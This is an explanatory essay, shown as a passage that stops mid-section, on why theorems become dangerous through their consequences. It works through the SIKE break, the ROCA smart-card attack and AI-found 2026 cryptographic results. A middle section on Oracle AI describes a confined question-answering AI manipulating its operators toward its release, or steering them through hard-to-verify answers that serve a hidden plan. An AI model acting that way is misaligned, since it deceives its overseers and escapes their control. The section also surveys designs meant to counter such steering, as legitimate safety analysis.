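# Why the danger of a mathematical result lies in its consequences, and why those consequences cannot be fully checked

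## What does it mean to call a theorem dangerous?

A theorem is a mathematical statement that someone has proved. Most theorems never affect anyone's safety, and mathematicians publish them without asking whether they might. But some affect systems that people rely on. The clearest example is encryption, where a mathematical discovery can let a laptop break a previously unbreakable cipher overnight.

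The question is more pressing now that AI systems are proving many theorems. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) lists a disproof of the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions by Anthropic's model Claude Fable and a solution of the Navier–Stokes problem by an unreleased OpenAI model. The article describes most famous open problems as "relatively insulated from practical applications", with the security of public-key encryption as the main exception. That exception became more important in December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

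### Proof, consequence and closure

A proof starts from axioms, which mathematicians accept without proof, and each later step follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule of logic. The steps can be small enough for programs called interactive theorem provers to check. These programs are laborious to use because every proof has to proceed strictly from formalized axioms (Sarma and Hay, 2017, *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*).

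A statement is a deductive consequence of some other statements if the rules of logic alone lead from them to it. Take three premises about a safe:

1. The combination of every Corvin safe is its serial number multiplied by seven.
2. The safe in the town hall is a Corvin.
3. The serial number of the safe in the town hall is 4,012.

Together the three premises yield the combination, 28,084, but none of them contains that number, so someone who inspects them one at a time won't find it. All three are needed to open the safe. A retired locksmith might know the rule about serial numbers, a visitor might recognize the make, and a clerk might have the serial number on an inventory. Each could share what they know and honestly believe they had given nothing away.

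The simplest pattern of this kind derives R from "if P then Q", "if Q then R" and P, where P, Q and R can be any statements. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* use it as an exercise for automatic proof search.

The deductive closure of a set of statements S is the set of all its deductive consequences. In the safe example, the closure contains the combination, the premises themselves and infinitely many useless statements, such as "the combination is 28,084 or it is raining in Lima". Even a very small set therefore has an infinite closure. Logicians write S ⊢ h for "h is a deductive consequence of S". Adding a premise to S never removes a consequence, and it often adds some that follow from neither the old premises nor the new one alone, such as the combination of the safe.

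### What a cryptosystem rests on

A cryptosystem is a set of procedures for scrambling a message so that only the holder of a secret key can read it. For most of history, both parties had to agree on a shared secret key beforehand. Public-key systems removed that requirement, and ordinary secure web connections depend on them. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman introduced the best-known one, RSA, in 1977. The owner of an RSA key picks two secret prime numbers, p and q, and publishes their product n together with a number e. A sender turns a message m into mᵉ mod n, the remainder after dividing mᵉ by n. To recover m, the owner needs a private number d, chosen so that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If p = 61 and q = 53, then n = 3,233, and choosing e = 17 gives d = 2,753. Anyone who can factor 3,233 into 61 and 53 can compute d as easily as the owner did.

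Splitting 3,233 into its prime factors is trivial, but real keys use products of several hundred digits. AI Frontiers estimates that an ordinary computer would need trillions of years to break RSA. That estimate holds for known methods. Nobody has proved that no fast method exists, and in 1994 Peter Shor found one for quantum computers, although no machine could run it at the time. The security of RSA therefore depends on nobody having found a fast method that existing computers can run, and a mathematical discovery could change that.

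Public-key systems are more vulnerable to a new algorithm than shared-key ciphers are. Few mathematical operations have the structure that a public-key system needs, so one algorithm may affect a large share of the systems in use. Shared-key ciphers can use a huge variety of scrambling functions, and the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, quoted in AI Frontiers, calls them "so much nonlinear muddle".

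### An AI that outputs only mathematics

Researchers who worry about very capable AI have long considered building an "Oracle AI", a system that can only answer questions. Sarma and Hay write that such a system influences the world only through its user, so its builders might not immediately need to give it the right values. They also define a narrower kind, the domain-specific oracle, and their main example is a "math oracle".

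AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has been among the most interested critics of this idea. His *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* presents it as a conversation in which Alice proposes a question-answering AI and Bob doubts that anyone can make it want only to answer questions. They end with a system confined to questions of provability in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. The post *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes Yudkowsky saying he would be "extremely interested" if an AI that merely proved theorems could perform a pivotal act, by which he means a single action that saves the world. He thought it plausible that engineers could build a superhuman theorem prover without building an agent that pursues goals. Harmonic, a company building what it calls mathematical superintelligence, makes a related argument that AI systems need verifiable reasoning to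 be truthful and aligned with people, though it does not claim that mathematical output is harmless.

A system that outputs only theorems and proofs is appealing because it is hard to see how its output could hurt anyone. A theorem about prime numbers, for example, contains no orders, no description of a weapon, and no statement about banks, people or computers.

You cannot derive the name of a bank or the length of its keys from pure number theory. But readers can combine a theorem with other mathematics and with facts about the systems around them, and so reach conclusions that the theorem alone does not imply.

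Supporters of the idea rely on this as much as its critics do. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests that an AI producing machine-readable proofs could earn large sums in finance or materials science, and then help an intelligence agency that watches for dangerous AI research. It describes attacking the most widely used forms of cryptography as "the first and most obvious use" for that agency, and presents this as an advantage. A theorem prover is useful outside mathematics only if some of its theorems have consequences there, and harmful consequences arise in the same way as profitable ones.

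This objection applies less to Yudkowsky's own position. In an exchange recorded in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he is "pretty fine" with an AI that proves the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of primes. He is much less comfortable with one that designs nanomachinery, because only the nanomachinery has a path to pivotal impact. However, this judgment concerns one theorem and its likely uses, and does not extend to every theorem that such a system might prove.

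### A first schema

The objection can take a more exact form. Let B stand for background mathematics, the mathematics already known when a new result appears. Let D stand for deployment facts, meaning facts about systems in use, such as key formats, parameter sizes and the hardware that an attacker can get. Let T be the new result. Finally, let h be a hazard statement: a statement whose proof would give someone the means to do serious harm, for example "this procedure recovers keys of system S within a day". Then T is dangerous if

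B ∪ D ∪ {T} ⊢ h, while B ∪ D ⊬ h.

In words, B, D and T together yield the hazard statement, and B and D without T did not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that T states that a certain procedure factors any number of a special form in at most 10¹⁸ steps. B contains the familiar fact that the factors of an RSA number give the private key. D contains the facts that system S generates its keys in that special form and that rented computers can perform 10¹⁸ such steps in an afternoon. Together, these imply the hazard statement. But T mentions neither S nor keys, and a number theorist who had never heard of S would have no reason to hesitate over it.

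If D changes, the same theorem becomes a curiosity. A similar case arose in late November 2026, when Anthropic released a new attack on lattice-based encryption, a family of methods that cryptographers had expected to withstand quantum computers. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that all three independent reviewers it consulted judged the attack completely impractical, though one found the result surprising as theory. To run it, an attacker would need a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. To judge the attack impractical, the reviewers needed some idea of what machines people can build, which belongs to D and can't be learned from the mathematics alone.

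D is also the part of the schema that mathematicians are least used to checking. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for proofs that a program is safe. Such a proof protects a real system only if the mathematical model matches that system. The paper argues that nobody can take this match for granted, because an adversary will test it. A reviewer who declares a theorem harmless similarly relies on a description of the world, and an attacker who knows the world better may find that the description is wrong.

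The schema will need repair. A proved theorem T already follows from the axioms of mathematics, which are part of B, so strictly speaking T adds no consequence that B lacked. For now, the schema makes clear that "dangerous" describes a relation between a theorem, a body of mathematics and a state of the world.

### Three dangers that are easy to confuse

People who discuss the risks of a theorem-proving AI often mean different things. One risk is that it produces false proofs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* warns that language models may soon overwhelm the people who check proofs with subtly wrong ones. A false proof does harm when others rely on it. For example, a false proof that a cipher is secure can lead engineers to adopt a weak cipher. A false proof that a cipher is breakable does less damage, because the attack fails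 when somebody tries it.

Machine checking is a good, though incomplete, remedy for false proofs. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* lists three conditions for a checked proof to be reliable: the checking program must accept only genuine proofs, the underlying theory must be sound, and the definitions must capture what their users meant. Mathematicians can largely settle these matters once and then rely on them when checking each new theorem. Checking does not make a correct result less dangerous, and if anything it assures an attacker that the method will work.

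A system could also steer its users through its answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that perfect confinement does not remove this risk, because the answers affect the world. A system with aims of its own might choose answers that lead its operators to release it. Sarma and Hay add that a system could give hard-to-verify answers that advance a plan unknown to the user. Restricting the output to mathematics helps, but a theorem usually has many proofs, and the system could still have some influence through its choice among them. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives another reason to favour theorem proving: a system can do it with little or no knowledge of human psychology, and manipulation is much harder without that knowledge.

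Designs that counter an AI's attempts to steer its readers do not change the consequences of its honest answers. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* offers two such designs. The operators of the counterfactual Oracle shut it down before anyone reads its answer, which removes its motive to manipulate the reader. But a true theorem that breaks a cipher can still be used to break it after the shutdown. The low-bandwidth Oracle can only choose from a short list of answers that people know, or strongly suspect, to be safe. If the answers are theorems, somebody must first work out that they are safe, and whether anyone can do so is the point in dispute.

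The remaining danger is a true result with harmful consequences, and it is the only one at issue from here on. Unlike the others, it would persist even if a careful, well-meaning human mathematician had published the same theorem with a correct proof. If the theorem gave a fast way to recover keys, the keys would still be compromised. Sarma and Hay hold that flaws in a mathematical oracle carry no inherent risk as long as people use it solely within its domain. That may be right about flaws, but a flawless oracle can still prove a theorem that someone else applies outside that domain.

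The argument that no reviewer can fully rule out this danger has three parts. First, whether T is hazardous depends on B and D as well as on T. Second, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a hazard statement follows, and even a search restricted to short derivations can require more computation than anyone can carry out. Third, any person, committee or machine has drawn only some of the conclusions that follow from the information it has.

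## How can a theorem be harmless for years and then break a system in use?

In 1997 the number theorist Ernst Kani published *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials*. In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru used a theorem from it to recover secret keys from SIKE, a leading candidate for encryption that would withstand quantum computers. The theorem became dangerous in 2011, when other cryptographers proposed a system to which it applied, but nobody noticed for eleven years.

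### The SIDH key exchange

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions of an equation such as y² = x³ + 6x² + x, plus one point that acts as zero. You can add any two points by a simple rule to get a third. Cryptographers take the coordinates from a finite number system, so each curve has finitely many points. The N-torsion of a curve consists of the points for which N copies add up to zero. You can choose two points in the N-torsion, P and Q, so that every point in it is some number of copies of P plus some number of copies of Q.

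An isogeny is a map from one elliptic curve to another that respects this addition. For the isogenies that matter here, the degree is the number of points the map sends to zero. Degrees multiply when one isogeny follows another, so an isogeny of degree 3¹³⁷ is a walk of 137 steps, each of degree 3, through a network of curves.

In 2011, David Jao and Luca De Feo used such walks to build a key exchange called SIDH (supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman). Alice and Bob start at the same public curve E₀. Alice takes a secret walk of degree 2ᵃ, Bob takes one of degree 3ᵇ, and each sends the other the curve where their walk ends. In the smallest version meant for real use, the network has about 2⁴³⁰ curves, and nobody knew a fast way to find Bob's walk from its start and end curves.

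To finish, Alice has to repeat her walk starting from Bob's curve, so that they both end at the same place. The point P + sQ determines her walk from E₀, where s is her secret number and P and Q generate the 2ᵃ-torsion of E₀. Bob keeps his isogeny φ secret but publishes the images φ(P) and φ(Q). Alice can then compute φ(P) + sφ(Q), which determines her walk from his curve.

Cryptographers knew that the images gave an attacker information about Bob's walk beyond its two ends. Christophe Petit showed in *Faster algorithms for isogeny problems using torsion point images* (2017) that the images made the problem easier for unbalanced versions of SIDH, in which one walk is much longer than the other. No such attack was known for the balanced versions that people proposed to use.

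SIKE was the engineered form of SIDH. Its designers submitted it in 2017 to the competition held by NIST, the US standards agency, to choose post-quantum cryptography. Its main attraction was its small public keys, which took 330 bytes in the smallest version, compared with 800 for the smallest version of ML-KEM, the lattice-based system that NIST eventually standardized. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tried SIKE on live browser connections, always alongside a conventional key exchange. NIST kept SIKE in the competition for a fourth round in early July 2022, and Castryck and Decru posted their attack at the end of that month.

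### How Kani's theorem recovers the key

The product E₁ × E₂ of two elliptic curves is a two-dimensional object whose points are pairs with one point from each curve. Mathematicians can glue the two curves by matching the N-torsion of one with that of the other and treating every matched pair as zero. The result is usually the Jacobian of a genus-two curve, which does not separate into two elliptic curves. Occasionally it is again a product of two elliptic curves, and Kani worked out exactly when this happens.

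In the case that matters for SIDH, two isogenies α and β start from the same curve E and lead to E₁ and E₂. Their degrees d₁ and d₂ have no common factor. If d₁ + d₂ = N and the gluing matches α(R) with β(R) for every point R in the N-torsion of E, then the result splits into a product. Kani also proved a converse, that every such splitting comes from essentially this kind of configuration.

Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, turned this into a test for guesses about Bob's walk:

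1. Guess the first step or steps of the walk. If the guess is right, the rest of the walk is an isogeny of degree 3ʳ from the guessed curve to Bob's public curve.
2. Choose a power of two, 2ᵗ, larger than 3ʳ, and let c = 2ᵗ − 3ʳ.
3. Construct an isogeny of degree c from the guessed curve to some new curve C.
4. Glue C to Bob's public curve along the 2ᵗ-torsion. This requires the images of the torsion points under both isogenies. The attacker can compute one set, and Bob has published the other.
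5. Look at the result. If it is a product of two elliptic curves, the guess was right.

A wrong guess almost never produces a product by accident. If its outcome behaves like a random one, the chance is about 10/p, where p is the prime that fixes the number system. For the smallest version of SIKE, that is less than one in 10¹²⁹. The attacker can therefore confirm the walk a few steps at a time, using at most a few hundred tests, even though there are roughly 3¹³⁷ possible walks.

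Step 3 relies on another feature of SIKE. Its curve E₀, given by y² = x³ + 6x² + x, has a map to itself that multiplies every point by −4 when applied twice. An attacker can use this map to easily construct an isogeny of degree c whenever c has the form u² + 4v². With the toy values 2ᵗ = 32 and 3ʳ = 27, c is 32 − 27 = 5, which equals 1² + 4 × 1², so the construction works.

The first version of the paper reported that the attack took about 62 minutes on a single processor core against SIKEp434, the smallest version proposed for real use. Among the larger versions, SIKEp503 took about 2 hours 19 minutes, SIKEp610 about 8 hours 15 minutes, and SIKEp751 about 20 hours 37 minutes. Castryck and Decru later cut the time for SIKEp434 to about ten minutes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) cites SIKE as a competitor that was completely broken "in an hour on a laptop".

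In the terms of the schema:

- T is Kani's theorem.
- B contains the formulas for gluing elliptic curves and for taking small steps between two-dimensional objects. The oldest of them date from the nineteenth century.
- D contains the SIKE specification, including the starting curve, the degrees of the walks and the images φ(P) and φ(Q) in every public key, together with the speed of an ordinary processor.
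- h is "this procedure recovers a SIKEp434 key in about an hour".

The published images were the decisive entry in D. The special starting curve helped the attack, but Damien Robert soon showed in *Breaking SIDH in polynomial time* (2022) that an attacker could do without it by working in eight dimensions. Nobody found a similar way to do without the images. Isogeny-based systems that don't publish them, such as the key exchange CSIDH and the signature scheme SQIsign, survived the attack. Designers have since used Kani's theorem, on which the attack relied, to build a faster variant of SQIsign.

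For the first 14 of the 25 years, Kani's theorem was harmless to SIDH because SIDH did not exist. Even a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect logic could not have connected the two. The design of SIDH in 2011 supplied the missing premises. From then until 2022, the danger followed from public knowledge, but the theorem still looked harmless because nobody had worked out the connection. Jao later told Ars Technica that the attack used mathematics from the 1990s and 2000s and that somebody could have noticed it at any time.

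### Coppersmith's method and a library for smart cards

SIKE never protected anything important on its own, so breaking it did little damage. However, a theorem that Don Coppersmith published in 1996 eventually affected identity cards that people were using.

Coppersmith's method finds small solutions to equations about remainders. Given a number n whose factors are unknown and a polynomial f of degree d with leading coefficient 1, it quickly finds every whole number x with absolute value below about n^(1/d) for which f(x) is divisible by n. It does this by combining many polynomials that share the solution x into one with small coefficients. The value of this new polynomial at x is divisible by a known number but smaller than that number in absolute value, so it must be zero. This makes x a solution of an ordinary polynomial equation, which is easy to solve.

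A variant of the method factors n = p × q when the attacker already knows roughly half the digits of p. Coppersmith saw this himself, so cryptographers always considered his theorem relevant to RSA, as a warning not to leak parts of a key. The method is useless against properly random primes because they leak nothing.

The chip maker Infineon supplied a library that did not choose its primes in the usual way. Matus Nemec, Marek Sys, Petr Svenda and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that every prime had the form

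p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M),

where M is the product of the first several primes, and only k and a vary. This form probably made it quicker to find primes on a slow chip, because a number of this kind is never divisible by any of the small primes in M. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, p has 1,024 bits and M has about 971, which leaves only about 53 bits for k. An attacker who knew a would know the remainder of p on division by M, and Coppersmith's method would then find k almost at once.

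There are too many possible values of a to try them all. But the method needs much less information than M provides. Nemec and colleagues replaced M with a smaller divisor of it, chosen so that powers of 65537 leave far fewer different remainders. They could then run Coppersmith's method on every remainder. They estimated a worst case of about two hours on one processor core for a 512-bit key, 97 days for a 1,024-bit key and 141 years for a 2,048-bit key. With the work divided among a thousand rented cores, the 2,048-bit key would take about seven weeks.

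The attack, known as ROCA, affected about 760,000 Estonian identity cards in a country of 1.3 million people. Estonians used the cards to sign contracts and log in to government services. The government suspended the cards' certificates in November 2017 and had holders switch to a different type of key that the same chips could produce.

In this case T, Coppersmith's theorem, was well known, and so was its relevance to RSA. The missing premise was the formula Infineon's code used to generate primes. Infineon had not published it, so the researchers inferred it from patterns in large numbers of keys. Someone reviewing the theorem in 1996 could have listed "primes with a guessable structure" as a danger, but mathematics alone could not have revealed that a future smart card would generate them.

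These two cases don't show how often this happens. Most theorems from 1996 and 1997 have never led to a broken system, and these two are famous because they did.

### Results from 2026 that broke nothing in use

AI systems produced several attacks in 2026 that sounded alarming and left deployed systems intact, each for a different reason.

#### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate for a post-quantum digital signature, a method of proving who sent a message. Its security rests on the difficulty of finding the transformation between two descriptions of the same lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice, called a nontrivial automorphism, could exploit it. They had not established whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's lattice. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos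 Preview found one after about 60 hours of work.

Somebody published a result of the form "if P then Q", apparently without harm to HAWK, and a separate discovery later established P. Even then, the step was easy to miss. Two copies of the model worked on the idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

For HAWK-256, a small test version, the expected number of operations needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The full-size versions remained impractical to attack, but users would need keys twice as long to regain the original level of security. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out on his blog Cryptography Engineering that HAWK existed mainly to be more efficient than its rivals, so longer keys removed most of the reason to choose it. He adds that the attack does not work against the related scheme Falcon, which relies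 on a different problem.

The attack endangered no one because no one was using HAWK, so D did not include a system to attack. If NIST had standardized HAWK before the attack was found, the same symmetry would have weakened signatures that people relied on.

#### Seven-round AES

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is the most widely used shared-key cipher in the world. It scrambles data by repeating the same operation for ten to fourteen rounds, depending on the version. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview improved an attack on a seven-round version.

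Attacks in this family store a huge table of partial results and search it for matches. One stage of an earlier attack had to try 256 values. Mythos Preview found a way to compute table entries that are the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so an attacker no longer has to try them all. Each entry takes more computation, but the attack improves overall by a factor of 200 to 800.

The improved attack still needs about 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a quadrillion years. The attack would also break only a shortened version of the cipher, which has three fewer rounds than the real one and which nobody uses. Cryptography Engineering describes the result as a modest improvement on work from 2013, and notes that the claimed speedup is open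 to doubt because the attack is too large to run.

An attack can also be practical and still harmless. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview can recover the key of a 13-round version of the cipher LEA in under an hour on a desktop computer. The standard version of LEA has 24 rounds.

#### The lattice papers

The four lattice papers that Anthropic released on 30 November 2026 concern systems already in use. The most important of these, ML-KEM, is used in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage, according to Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. One paper gives a new quantum algorithm for the kind of problem that ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA rely on. According to MeriTalk's summary, the other three show how solving one lattice problem helps solve another and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work.

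ML-KEM builds its lattices from blocks with a special algebraic structure, which keeps keys small and computation fast. Two numbers describe such a lattice: the degree n, which is the size of each block, and the rank k, which is the number of blocks. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of independent cryptographers, gives the running time of the new algorithm as roughly

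n^(poly(k) × log n),

where poly(k) stands for some polynomial in k. For a fixed rank, this grows much more slowly as n increases than the cost of any attack that cryptographers had thought possible. Computer scientists call such growth quasi-polynomial.

The formula describes what happens as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA fix n at 256 at every security level. The designers add security by increasing the rank, k, which makes the new attack less efficient. Scott Aaronson, a specialist in quantum computing, had written before the release that the underlying problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes his later update, in which he calls the exponential dependence on rank the most important new information.

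The constants hidden in the formula matter just as much. With base-2 logarithms, n^(log n) for n = 256 is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which would be a frighteningly small number. But a multiplier of 16 in the exponent would turn it into 2¹⁰²⁴. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the standards. If every atom in the observable universe had performed a billion billion operations a second since the Big Bang, the total would be only about 2³⁸⁵. (NPR gave the figure of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ as a number of quantum bits, which would make it the size of the machine, but CIRG's figure counts operations.)

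Computer scientists call a method galactic if it outperforms other methods only on inputs far too large to occur in practice. At real key sizes, this attack is much slower than older attacks, which are themselves too slow to be practical. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Now It Can Be Told* that current systems apparently don't use this kind of encryption on its own, so an attacker would also have to break a second form of encryption.

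It is less certain how long the verdict will last. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*, says the necessary resources are "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". That is a safe statement only about the present algorithm, and CIRG considers it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future. It is unknown whether they will reduce the resources needed at n = 256. Anthropic tried and failed to extend the attack to widely deployed systems, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), but still said that the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

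### The Riemann Hypothesis and the value of fame as a warning

On 20 November 2026, ten days before the lattice papers, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann Hypothesis and a generalization of it. If fame or depth made a theorem dangerous, this would have been the most dangerous one of the year. It was natural to worry, because the theorem concerns prime numbers and RSA keys are built from them.

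The Riemann Hypothesis is a statement about where the zeta function equals zero. These positions control how evenly the primes spread among the whole numbers. The generalized version covers a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, which do the same for primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those ending in 3. Alpöge released the proof of the generalized version as about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the code passed several machine checks, including one by an independently written program, and that it relies only on Lean's standard axioms.

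The cryptographer Sophie Schmieg writes in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) that the result means "nothing at all" for cryptography. The search for primes, where the hypothesis comes closest to RSA, shows why.

To create an RSA key, a computer picks large numbers and tests whether they are prime. In 1976 Gary Miller described a test that is fast and never wrong, provided that the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true. In a later version of his argument, it is enough to test n with every base up to 2(ln n)², where a base is a number used to check n for signs that it is composite. For a 1,024-bit number, that means about a million bases. In practice, computers try a few dozen random bases, which leaves a negligible chance of error. Since 2002 there has also been a fast test that is always right and doesn't depend on the hypothesis. A proof of the hypothesis therefore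 removes the condition from Miller's theorem but doesn't change how keys are generated. An attacker also needs to find the prime factors of a composite number, which is a different task from recognizing a prime.

A broader argument applies to any attack whose analysis assumed the hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* notes that large parts of number theory, and some results in computing, were already proved assuming the generalized version. A proof makes the theory behind a program more certain without making the program any faster. Someone with a key-recovery program that worked only if the hypothesis was true could have run it years ago, without waiting for a proof, and checked whether the key decrypted the message.

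The hypothesis's fame may even help the reviewer, because mathematicians have spent more than a century working out what would follow if it were true. Few people had done anything comparable for Kani's theorem. However, the 17 million lines of the proof contain a great many intermediate results that have had only a few weeks of attention. Schmieg's answer covers only the statement that Alpöge proved, so somebody could still find a use for one of the steps.

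A result's technical depth is no better a guide to its danger. Cryptography Engineering finds it particularly concerning that the HAWK attack required no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of familiar tools. Yet that attack ended a serious candidate for standardization, while the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis left every cryptosystem as secure as before. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, makes the same distinction for P versus NP, the question of whether problems with easily checked solutions are also easy to solve. Even if they were, the effect on cryptography would depend on how efficiently they could be solved in practice.

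### Why a clearance can expire

The schema from the previous section needs a date. Write Bₜ and Dₜ for B and D as they stand at time t. A reviewer who clears T in 2026 judges, at best, that

B₂₀₂₆ ∪ D₂₀₂₆ ∪ {T} ⊬ h.

The theorem T will be the same in 2036, but B and D will not, and they change in different ways.

Background mathematics only grows, so a new theorem can make a harmless old result dangerous but can't make a dangerous one harmless. (A better defence counts as a change in D, because it protects people only once they install it.) In 2009 Craig Gentry introduced a system for computing on encrypted data. According to the cr.yp.to blog (2026), later work found that a quantum computer can quickly break the system when it uses its standard algebraic structure. The design had drawn more than 14,000 citations, but few people seem to have heard about the attack. CIRG also mentions recent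 attacks, run on ordinary computers, that target structured lattices and use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. A reviewer looking for threats to encryption might well have passed over a result about logic puzzles.

An old attack can also become easier to carry out. The danger of Shor's 1994 factoring method depends on how large a quantum computer it needs and how large a one people can build. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a paper dated 23 November 2026 used AI-assisted optimization to make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient. If the attack now needs a smaller machine, Shor's theorem became more dangerous that week, although no machine large enough existed yet.

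A mathematical result can also become less dangerous when the systems it threatens are withdrawn or changed. The HAWK team withdrew its scheme from NIST's process on 29 July 2026, the day after Anthropic published the attack, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. The symmetry remains in the lattice, but it no longer threatens a likely standard. Estonia likewise changed the keys on its identity cards to protect them from Coppersmith's method. Governments are trying to replace RSA before anyone builds a large quantum computer. MeriTalk reports that US agencies must move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035.

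Retiring a cryptographic scheme protects signatures better than it protects secrets. Once nobody accepts an old signature scheme, a signature forged under it is useless. But an adversary may have copied an encrypted message years earlier and kept it. If a theorem published in 2040 breaks a cipher that everyone abandoned in 2035, the adversary can still use it to read copied messages from 2030.

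## If a theorem already follows from the axioms, what does publishing it add?

The first schema called a theorem T dangerous when background mathematics B, deployment facts D and T together yield a hazard statement h, while B and D alone do not. No theorem can meet that condition. The proof of T starts from axioms that belong to B, so anyone who has B can write out the proof and carry on from there. Whatever follows from B, D and T therefore follows from B and D. If Cn(S) stands for the deductive closure of a set S, then

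Cn(B ∪ D ∪ {T}) = Cn(B ∪ D).

Qiu, Wang and Xu (2026) prove a general version of this in *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric*. Their procedure goes through a finite store of statements and deletes each one that the remaining statements already imply. The store may shrink a great deal, but its closure, the set of all statements that follow from it, stays the same.

Dropping the second half of the schema, which requires that B and D alone don't yield h, doesn't help. T would then count as dangerous whenever B, D and T together yield h. If B and D already yield h, "2 + 2 = 4" would count as dangerous too, because B and D still yield h when it is added. Taken literally, the schema makes either every theorem dangerous or none.

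In the disclosure of December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stress that the weaknesses their models found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Yet both companies restricted access to the findings, which would be pointless if discovering them had added nothing. Similarly, a method for recovering SIKE keys followed from the axioms and the published design long before anyone applied Kani's theorem to SIKE.

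The puzzle does not arise for facts about the world. No axiom implies the formula Infineon's library used for its primes, so the closure of B ∪ D grew when researchers worked it out. The first schema is correct for such discoveries and fails only for theorems.

### Information for a reader with limited time

Information theory, the mathematical study of how much a receiver can learn from a message, has a similar problem. By its classical measures, running a fixed procedure on some data cannot meaningfully increase the information in it. Yet mathematicians gain knowledge by reasoning from axioms, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out. They trace the conflict to an assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. For an observer with limited power, computation can create information, and the amount depends on the observer. (The philosopher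 Jaakko Hintikka used the term "depth information" for the content that deduction cannot increase.)

One example is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short secret seed of, say, 256 bits into a string of a million bits that looks random. An observer with unlimited computing power could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the one that reproduces the string and predict everything that comes next. This observer would learn nothing new from being given the seed. A real observer cannot try that many seeds and, if the generator is as strong as cryptographers believe, has no better method, so learning the seed makes an unpredictable string predictable. Publishing a theorem can likewise give people knowledge that follows from the axioms but that they could not feasibly have worked out themselves.

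### Danger as a fall in search cost

The schema works again if it refers to what somebody can find instead of what follows. Let cost(h | S) be the number of steps that a particular searcher needs to find a derivation of h from the statements in S. For a searcher with a budget of b steps, T is dangerous for h if

cost(h | B ∪ D) > b ≥ cost(h | B ∪ D ∪ {T}).

In words, the searcher cannot afford to find h without T and can afford to find it with T.

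Suppose the search takes 2⁸⁰ steps without T and 2⁴⁵ with it. A student can leave a computer running for a day at a billion steps a second, which is slightly more than 2⁴⁶ steps in total. The search would take this computer about 38 million years without T but just under ten hours with it, so T is dangerous in the student's hands.

An intelligence agency has ten million processors, each ten times as fast as the student's, and can spend a year on the problem, so its budget is about 2⁸¹ steps. The agency would find h in 140 days without T, so by this definition T is not dangerous when the agency has it, even though T cuts the wait to less than a thousandth of a second. But a budget has to include a deadline, because if the agency needs the answer within a week, its budget falls to about 2⁷⁶ steps and T becomes dangerous again.

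These figures measure the work of searching for a derivation. The operation counts for the HAWK attack instead measure the work of running an attack that somebody has already found. That running time belongs in the hazard statement, in words such as "within a day". The search work for HAWK can be roughly measured by the time Claude Mythos Preview spent finding the symmetry, which was about 60 hours.

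### Why the search shrinks more than the proof

A proof that cites T is not much shorter than one that doesn't. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives an inequality that, applied to T and h, reads

‖h‖ ≤ ‖T‖ + ‖T → h‖ + |h| + a constant.

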